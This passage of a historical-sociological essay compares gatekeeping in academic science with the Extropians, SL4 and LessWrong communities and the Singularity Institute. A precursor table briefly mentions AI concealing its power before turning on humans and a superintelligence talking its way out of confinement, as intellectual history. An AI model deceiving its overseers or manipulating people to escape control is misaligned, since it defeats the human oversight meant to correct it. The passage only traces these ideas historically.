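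Their comparison also found that the two fields share several concerns, such as transparency and weak governance, even though they seldom discuss each other. Text analysis can therefore detect common ideas without citations, as a study of the mailing lists would need to do. The maker of the searchable Extropians archive has already grouped its messages by similarity of meaning, so one could look for early versions of an idea that were worded differently. But similar meaning doesn't prove influence, because two people may have the same thought independently or take it from the same book.

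### Who had the ideas first

One original idea can matter more to a research area than many competent papers. Crane took this into account when she studied innovations among the rural sociologists, and one could try something similar with the online groups by looking for the first statements of ideas that others later took up.

The Extropians seem to do very well on this measure. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, went through the archive and was "constantly surprised" by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk the list had already covered in 1996. But the list did not necessarily originate the ideas it covered early. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk that runs from 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler worried that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth,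 to 1993. Several entries anticipate ideas that the three groups or their members became known for.

| Idea | Earlier statement | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that design better machines must have aims that serve people | I. J. Good, 1959 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, 2001 |
| An association should study the dangers of superintelligence | Good, 1970 | The Singularity Institute, 2000 |
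| A machine conceals its growing power until it is ready to turn on humans | Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | The "treacherous turn" in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014 |
| A superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement | Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Yudkowsky's AI box experiments, 2002 and 2005 |

The later versions developed the earlier ideas. Good's remark about the aims of machines takes up one sentence, whereas Yudkowsky wrote a treatise on how to build a machine with such aims. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly, and argued that such a prisoner would eventually offer "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Yudkowsky tried a similar scenario on real people. If we counted only first statements, the people who developed Good's and Vinge's ideas would get no credit.

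Muehlhauser and Tabarrok had the benefit of hindsight. A reader who already knows about the treacherous turn will recognise it in a novel from 1977, though readers at the time may have seen only a good plot. One commenter accused Muehlhauser of cherry-picking because the timeline left out everyone who doubted that AI was dangerous. Muehlhauser asked for examples of such criticism from before 1993, and the commenter replied that people do not usually criticise an idea before it becomes popular. The exchange points to a general weakness of the method, which finds the precursors of successful ideas but overlooks the many other ideas people were discussing at the time.

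The timeline stops two years after the Extropians list opened, so it can't show what the list added. Muehlhauser wrote that members proposed many important new ideas in hundreds of discussions, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and others later developed them in public. He may well be right, but he didn't say which ideas he meant, so nobody can check whether they were new.

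Such a list is hard to compile because the surviving record is incomplete. In June 1999 the subscriber Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that the Extropians mailing list had once been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else, and that nobody had archived its early days. Yudkowsky, who had thought the list began in 1996, compared the loss to the burning of a great library. Muehlhauser believed that everything before 1998 was private. Wei Dai then found messages from 1996 and 1997 in the archive, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

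The public archive begins around 1996, which may be why Tabarrok found so much in that year. Members could have raised the same points in 1992, or taken them from Vinge's 1993 essay. An idea's first appearance in the archive shows only that somebody on the list had it by then.

The evidence favours Muehlhauser's view that these ideas developed gradually as they passed between many people. He hoped the history would reduce "unwarranted hero worship", an unusual aim for the head of Yudkowsky's own institute if its supporters were meant to credit Yudkowsky with everything. The evidence also suggests that several of the central ideas came before the network. Good returned to the subject repeatedly between 1959 and 1982, but no lasting research area formed around him. The Extropians and their successors may have contributed more by repeating the basic arguments to one another until some people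 decided to work on them than by inventing those arguments.

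## Who decided whose work was heard

A count of papers or messages includes only work that got past whoever controlled the venue. In academia, thesis directors decide when a student's work is ready, and professors decide whom to recommend for jobs. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote more than a thousand letters of recommendation. Conference organisers choose whom to invite, and editors and referees choose what journals print. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* divides a journal's verdict into three judgements: an editor decides whether a paper deserves review, referees make recommendations, and the editor then accepts or rejects it. The AI risk groups mostly had no referees or thesis directors, but somebody still owned the lists, set their rules and chose whom to hire.

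### Crane on journal editors

Crane studied the decisions of social science journals in a 1967 article, "The Gatekeepers of Science", five years before her book. Noel (2022), in *Opening Up of Editorial Activities at Chemistry Journals*, traces her use of "gatekeeper" to the political scientist Alfred De Grazia and credits her with evidence that a discipline can have an "establishment". According to *Enabling the Voices of Marginalized Groups of People in Theoretical Business Ethics*, Crane held that editors of influential journals tended to support orthodox views in their fields, though some were more receptive to new ideas than others.

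She also asked whether hiding authors' names from referees helps. According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* pioneered the practice in the 1950s by telling authors to put their names and institutions on a detachable cover page. If referees had been favouring major universities, authors from minor ones should have done relatively better at journals that hid names. Zuckerman and Merton report in *Patterns of Evaluation in Science* that Crane found much the same gap in publication between major and minor universities whether or not journals hid names.

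They called the finding highly tentative because Crane knew what the journals had published but not what authors had submitted. Some invented figures show why the submissions matter.

| Journal | Submitted (major / minor universities) | Acceptance rate (major / minor) | Published (major / minor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows names to referees | 100 / 100 | 40% / 20% | 40 / 20 |
| Hides names | 200 / 100 | 30% / 30% | 60 / 30 |

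Both journals publish two papers from major universities for every one from a minor university, but only the first journal accepts papers from the two groups at different rates. Someone who saw only the published papers would wrongly conclude that hiding names had changed nothing.

Zuckerman and Merton had the missing information for one journal, the *Physical Review*, which was the leading journal in physics. They were given access to its files for 1948 to 1956, including rejections. The journal accepted 91 per cent of single-author papers from leading university departments and 72 per cent of those from other universities. When Zuckerman and Merton sorted the authors into three ranks by reputation, the acceptance rates were 90, 86 and 73 per cent, from the highest rank to the lowest.

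Most of this gap seems to have come from the journal's two editors, who chose which papers to send to outside referees and what to do with the rest. They decided most papers without referees, including 87 per cent of those from top-ranked authors, 73 per cent from the middle rank and 58 per cent from the lowest. The referees were not responsible for the gap, since they favoured acceptance in 59 per cent of their judgements on middle-ranked authors and the same share on the lowest-ranked.

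The editors may have recognised better work. The journal accepted 96 per cent of papers from top-ranked authors in their thirties and 80 per cent from those over fifty, whereas if the editors had been deferring to eminence, the oldest eminent physicists should have done best. Still, the referees' even-handedness can't show that the editors were fair, because the referees saw few of the top-ranked authors' papers.

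Later experiments gave mixed results. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) describes one at the *American Economic Review*, which hid the author's name on every other paper for two years. Hiding names made no difference to the relative success of authors at the very top or bottom of the academic hierarchy, but authors in between did worse, in some groups by more than seven percentage points. Largent and Snodgrass judged the experimental evidence on status bias inconclusive. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) reports a clearer bias in a later experiment, at a 2017 conference on web search and data mining. Reviewers who could see names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions more than reviewers of the same papers who could not.

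Crane's result on anonymity is therefore shaky, but other evidence supports her larger point that established scientists have a disproportionate say. At the *Physical Review*, 12 per cent of the outside referees came from the top rank, but they made a third of all the referees' judgements.

### Rules on the mailing lists

The managers of the Extropians list tried to control its quality as early as 1993. May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that members were complaining about noise late that year. The managers tried ratings for posters and their posts, and even quotas on how many messages a person could send. May thought these measures were well-intentioned but failed, and were worse than the problem they were meant to solve.

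By early 1994 May had left, and so had Perry Metzger, who had started the list. May said only that they had their own reasons, so the new rules may not have driven them out. He was also writing two years after he left, and knew about the list's later decline only from others. But both departures show that although the managers could restrict how much people wrote, they could not make prolific members stay. May already had another busy list to write for, Cypherpunks, which discussed cryptography and privacy.

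In May 1998 the Extropians tried separating people instead. More announced that the existing list would continue as Extropians-Open, which anyone could join, including "anti-Extropian" non-members. A second list, Extropians-Select, would admit only people with a current paid membership of the Extropy Institute. Its subscribers would discuss ideas in depth and plan how to spread them, without debating the basic values. This partly restored an older arrangement, since the original list had once been open only to paying members. Paying a fee shows commitment, but it does not test competence the way a referee is supposed to. The plan also let the institute's supporters discuss strategy without critics present, while critics could still use the open list.

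Yudkowsky was far more selective when he started the Singularitarian list in April 1999. Applicants he did not already know had to send him an intended first post, a reason he should be "begging" them to join, or some other information about themselves. He admitted that his standards were not fair and would follow supply and demand. The movement had many intelligent people but little money, so he expected to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest while holding poor enthusiasts to the strictest standards. He would remove anyone who could not spell, reason or keep to the topic, or who made private messages public, and refer them to the Extropians.

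No journal could openly publish such a policy, but Yudkowsky wanted to bring together people who could help one another's projects, not to judge research. An investor could help without contributing any ideas. Yudkowsky also wrote in the charter that controlling the list gave him no authority over other Singularitarians or over who counted as one.

On SL4, which began in 2000, Yudkowsky controlled the subject more than the membership. When the list held its first live chat in 2002, he warned that the list's moderation might apply to the chat too, though he did not yet know whether live conversation needed it. The list's preference for advanced topics required somebody to decide which topics were advanced. If a newcomer questioned whether the Singularity would happen, Yudkowsky, as the list's owner, could treat the question as the most important objection or as a repeat of an argument that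 subscribers had settled years earlier.

SL4 lost its influence without anyone closing it. In March 2011 a subscriber proposed formally shutting it down, and later noted that LessWrong was about a thousand times more active. The few people who responded disagreed, so the subscriber eventually left. Another former reader had stopped posting there because people had to subscribe to a mailing list, whereas anyone could read a comment on *Overcoming Bias*.

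Wei Dai wanted to copy the archive of old messages to Google Groups. He had asked Yudkowsky for the original files a few years earlier but received no reply. Another user had saved the public web pages instead. An archive's owner can thus, even by doing nothing, affect what later readers can find.

Control of LessWrong changed hands more deliberately in 2016 and 2017, when Vaniver, who held the half-joking title "benevolent dictator for life", put Oliver Habryka in charge of rebuilding the site. The history on LessWrong does not identify who gave Vaniver that title. The new team could change how the site worked, including how votes filtered what readers saw, but Yudkowsky and other leading writers had left, so it also needed people to write there again.

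### How participation led to work

In universities, publications help people win posts and grants. The groups had a shorter, less formal route to a position, through the Singularity Institute. In December 2009 the institute invited LessWrong's readers to become visiting fellows. It asked for ability, a serious interest in rationality and a passion for reducing risks to humanity's survival. An academic publication record was only a bonus, as was being different from the typical LessWrong user.

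People applied by email, which was easier than applying to a doctoral programme, and the institute explicitly encouraged applications from those who doubted they were good enough. But *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered fellows only room, board and, if necessary, airfare. The lack of a salary must have ruled out some capable people with families or debts.

The benefits were modest. A programmer from Sweden spent five weeks at the house in the summer of 2009, working on the Singularity Summit's website and on papers with Carl Shulman. By that December the programmer had returned to the house and had apparently found a software job nearby, partly to earn money to donate to the institute. Another participant, an intern that summer, had returned as a volunteer and was helping to write academic papers. Both warmly recommended the programme in comments on a recruitment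 notice, though people who had a bad time would have been less likely to comment there. The programmer also wrote that fellows did not have to share the institute's beliefs.

Some people excluded themselves because they thought they were not clever enough to write. Several commenters recalled that an older document by Yudkowsky, about the programmers he would need to build a friendly AI, had led them to think the institute had no use for anyone but geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the document needed updating, and said that he could work with a much smaller range of people than the programme's organisers could. Forums, like journals, cannot count the people who were too discouraged to submit anything.

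Readers' approval on LessWrong could bring a writer attention, but turning that attention into a job depended on donors such as Peter Thiel, whose support let the institute's staff decide which ideas someone would pursue full-time.

### Universities and forums compared

| Question | Established science | The three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter? | Anyone may submit a paper, but editors and referees decide what appears | Almost anyone on LessWrong and the open Extropians list, but only approved or paying members on some other lists |
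| Who grants recognition? | Editors, referees and hiring committees, usually with training in the field | Other participants, list owners, the institute's staff and donors |
| What does recognition bring? | Publications that count towards posts, promotion and grants | Attention and invitations, and paid work for a few |
| Where can a rejected person go? | Another journal or university | Another list, a personal website or a journal |

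The systems differ less at the point of entry than the table suggests. The *Physical Review* eventually accepted four in five of the single-author papers it received, so a competent physicist had a good chance of being published, though becoming competent was harder. People could post to the Extropians list without any training, but 117 messages might arrive in a day, and nobody had to read a newcomer's.

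Recognition in the groups was harder for outsiders to interpret than recognition in an academic field. An economist who sees that a physicist has published in the *Physical Review* can assume that specialists approved the work. Approval on SL4 might have meant that an argument was sound, or only that it suited what subscribers already believed. Outsiders had no easy way to tell which, so recognition in the groups was less useful to anyone who wanted a job elsewhere.

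A rejected writer had more alternatives online, at least at first. Yudkowsky had been dissatisfied with one list and started another, which cost him very little money. Scientists can also try another journal, but they cannot easily replace the audience of the best one. In a survey of 1,300 American academic physicists that Zuckerman and Merton cite, 77 per cent named the *Physical Review* among the journals they read most often, and no other journal reached more than 25 per cent.

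Moving to another institution sometimes seems to help researchers get published. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal wrote fifteen to twenty papers at the University of North Dakota that he could not publish. After he spent a few years at Harvard, mainstream journals published most of them. In the account that Largent and Snodgrass quote, Rosenthal suspected that his Harvard affiliation had helped, but conceded that other explanations were possible.

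People could find another audience much more easily than another job on AI risk. If SL4's owner removed someone, that person could write elsewhere the same evening. But in the early 2000s, people turned down by the Singularity Institute had almost no other employer to ask. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, but its jobs mostly suited people with doctorates.

### Two claims about power

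Defenders can argue that the forums had no elite gatekeeping, because anyone could post. There is good evidence for this in the open venues. Yudkowsky had no degree or academic position when he wrote to the Extropians, and he could recruit from their list for a list of his own. The programmers Hal Finney and Wei Dai became respected members without academic careers in the subjects they discussed. A philosophy journal might have sent their work to referees without asking about degrees, but they would have had to write in its style and wait for months.

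The claim is true of permission to speak in the open forums, but not of access to the smaller circles where people collaborated and found work. The Singularitarian list and Extropians-Select were closed to most people, and so was the private decision theory list of 2010, where some of the groups' best technical work took place. The institute chose its fellows, and MIRI later chose whom to invite to its workshops. These choices resemble the invitations that held Price's small elites together.

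Critics can argue the opposite, that owners, founders and funders were an elite as powerful as any in academia and answerable to fewer people. They can point out that Yudkowsky owned SL4, co-founded the institute that employed him, and founded LessWrong, from which the institute recruited. A physicist might edit a journal, run a laboratory and sit on a hiring committee, but would share those roles with many colleagues. One nineteen-year-old approved everyone on the Singularitarian list, while two editors and 354 outside referees judged the *Physical Review* papers that Zuckerman and Merton sampled.

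However, the claim confuses Yudkowsky's power over his list, which was almost complete, with the list's own power, which was very small. Being refused a place did not end anyone's career, and a rejected applicant could still reach the same audience through the Extropians. The editors of the *Physical Review* had less freedom, but their decisions affected whether physicists everywhere read a paper. By that comparison, the early list owners were much weaker than a scientific elite. The claim is more plausible for the period when large sums were involved. By the mid-2020s one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, was the leading funder of work on advanced AI risks, so its refusal could matter much more than removal from a mailing list.

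The charge that the list owners answered to fewer people is better founded. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* proposes that a claim in science should have a recorded basis, come from a process whose reliability others can measure, and stand up to scrutiny beyond its author's word. It argues that journals exempt their own decisions from this standard. The list owners did too. They published their rules and often explained them frankly, but no outside body could overrule Yudkowsky if he turned someone down. Repeating Zuckerman and Merton's study for the Singularitarian list would require Yudkowsky's correspondence with the people he rejected.

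The risk of members leaving did restrain owners, as SL4's decline shows, but it protected popular writers much better than obscure ones. If Wei Dai had left a list in protest, the others would have noticed, but hardly anyone would have known if a newcomer had left because the owner treated them unfairly.

### When the core owns the venue

Crane's most productive scientists also had some of this power. The eight high producers among the rural sociologists supervised some of their colleagues' theses, and such people often advise journals too. But in Crane's account they gained their position by publishing a great deal, which led others to seek them out. Ownership of a list could also explain the same pattern of ties. People may write to a list's owner because they admire his ideas, because they want him to approve their membership, or because he is about to choose the institute's next fellows.

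Yudkowsky both owned the venue and wrote constantly, so it is nearly impossible to tell which made him central. People who didn't own a venue provide better evidence. Dai never controlled any of the three groups, yet other participants built on his decision theory, and some of them worked with him for years. Damien Broderick didn't run the Extropians list, but he was usually at the centre of Sandberg's maps of it. Crane's claim that contributors can become central through what they write therefore still stands, though Broderick's position on the maps shows only that he was active, not influential.

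The evidence for Crane's claim that core members hold the others together is mixed. When Yudkowsky and other leading writers left LessWrong, the site declined although its software and archive remained, so owning the venue could not make up for losing productive people. But the wider community did not break up. According to LessWrong, its online and offline groups continued with less of a central focus, and Scott Alexander's blog drew the most readers. By then, members had friendships and local meetings that no longer depended on the site.

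The core's influence over recruits is the part of Crane's concept that fits best, but it works differently here. In Crane's research areas, productive scientists attracted students and shaped their interests through teaching and example. Yudkowsky hoped for something similar in 1999, when he wrote that a "core of high-quality readers and posters" would attract more of the same, and that enthusiasts would pick up practical sense from the business people on the list. But he planned to choose that core himself, before its members had produced anything together, and to favour people with money. Crane identified a core by who had already done the most work. A list owner who selects the central members in advance can create the same pattern of ties even if none of them has contributed to research.
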